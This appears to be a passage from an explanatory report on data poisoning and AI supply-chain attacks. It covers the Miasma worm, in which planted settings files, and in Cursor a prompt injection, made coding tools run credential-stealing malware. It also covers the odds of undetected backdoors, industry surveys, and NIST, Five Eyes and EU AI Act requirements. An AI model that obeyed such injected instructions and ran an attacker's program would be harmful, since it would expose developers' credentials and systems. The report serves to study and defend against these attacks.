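On June 5, 2026, GitHub's automatic systems disabled 73 of Microsoft's code repositories in 105 seconds. The cause was Miasma, a worm that steals passwords and access keys and uses them to spread. According to *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, the attackers used a stolen account to add settings files to a project. When a developer opened the project in a tool such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Cursor, the files made the tool run the attackers' program. The program collected credentials for GitHub and cloud services, then looked for more repositories to infect.

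The worm relied on a language model only in Cursor, where it used prompt injection, giving the model a written instruction to run the program as part of setting up the project. In Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the ordinary code editor VS Code, the settings started the program automatically, without a decision by a model.

NSFOCUS reports that the worm stole credentials and disrupted software builds, but does not report any altered training data or models. The worm attacked software near the training pipeline. Stolen credentials could let an attacker go on to poison a model, because a cloud key may open the storage where a company keeps its datasets and checkpoints. Earlier the same week, the attackers had hijacked the system that issues signatures for software packages and published infected packages with valid signatures.

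### Counting attacks that nobody sees

None of these cases is a confirmed instance of an outsider poisoning the training of a language model in public use. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, says the threat "is no longer theoretical", but its two examples are an attack on people who download models and a laboratory experiment. In May 2026, researchers found malware in the top trending repository on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The experiment studied medical misinformation in training data.

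How much comfort to take from this depends on how likely an attack is to come to light. Suppose that there had been 50 successful attacks, each with a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so silence would be fairly unsurprising. If each attack had a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance of complete silence would be about one in 70,000, and the lack of cases would be strong evidence that there had been far fewer. Nobody knows the real figure. It is probably low for a good backdoor, and a company that finds one has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

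The same uncertainty is no reason to assume that there are many hidden attacks. An attacker who wants a chatbot to repeat a falsehood can do it in a day, for the price of a web page, by putting the falsehood where the chatbot's search will find it. Poisoning the next model takes months to work, if it works at all, so many attackers may not bother. The exceptions would be attackers who need the change to last or stay hidden, such as an intelligence service that wants a backdoor in a coding agent.

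*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 28 organisations. Of these, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and they most often named poisoning as the greatest threat to their business. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) draws on responses from 139 practitioners. Organisations that had been exposed to threats, or expected to become targets, had put more defences in place. Both studies predate the spread of AI agents, and neither used a representative sample.

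At least one survey gives a figure for how often poisoning happens, although Vectra AI found none in the surveys it checked. In 2025 the compliance company IO polled about 3,000 security managers in the UK and the US, and roughly a quarter said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the previous year. That would be about 750 victims in one sample, which is hard to reconcile with how few cases have been documented. Many respondents probably counted broader problems, such as faulty data or a chatbot misled by a web page. A more useful survey would ask what the attacker changed, how the organisation found out and whether a model had trained on the altered data.

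### What governments ask for and what developers disclose

NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy describes the known defences against poisoning, including data cleaning, robust training and integrity checks on downloaded data, and their limits. In May 2025, security agencies in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand published more practical advice in a joint guide, *AI Data Security*. It covers the attacks that Carlini and colleagues described and asks organisations to record where their data came from, verify it with hashes and sign it. It also advises companies that build on someone else's model to ask the developer for assurances that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised, though a developer could truthfully give that assurance after little checking.

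The EU's AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. The Act does not specify a test that defences against poisoning must pass. If a system keeps learning in use, its makers must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to provide adequate cybersecurity.

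The law also requires reports of serious incidents, but it defines these by the harm they cause, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that found poisoned data before it caused such harm would generally not have to report it, so the law will do little to improve the count of attacks.

Developers volunteer little about how they check for poisoned data. Anthropic helped run the 250-document experiment, and Microsoft has published its backdoor scanner, but this research was done on test models, so customers can't learn from it what checks either company ran on its own products. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* are more specific about how they filtered out propaganda, and as far as they know, nobody had done such filtering before when training a language model. Larger developers may well have similar filters without mentioning them. Outsiders can't check because,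 as Zhang and colleagues point out, AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or what they keep.
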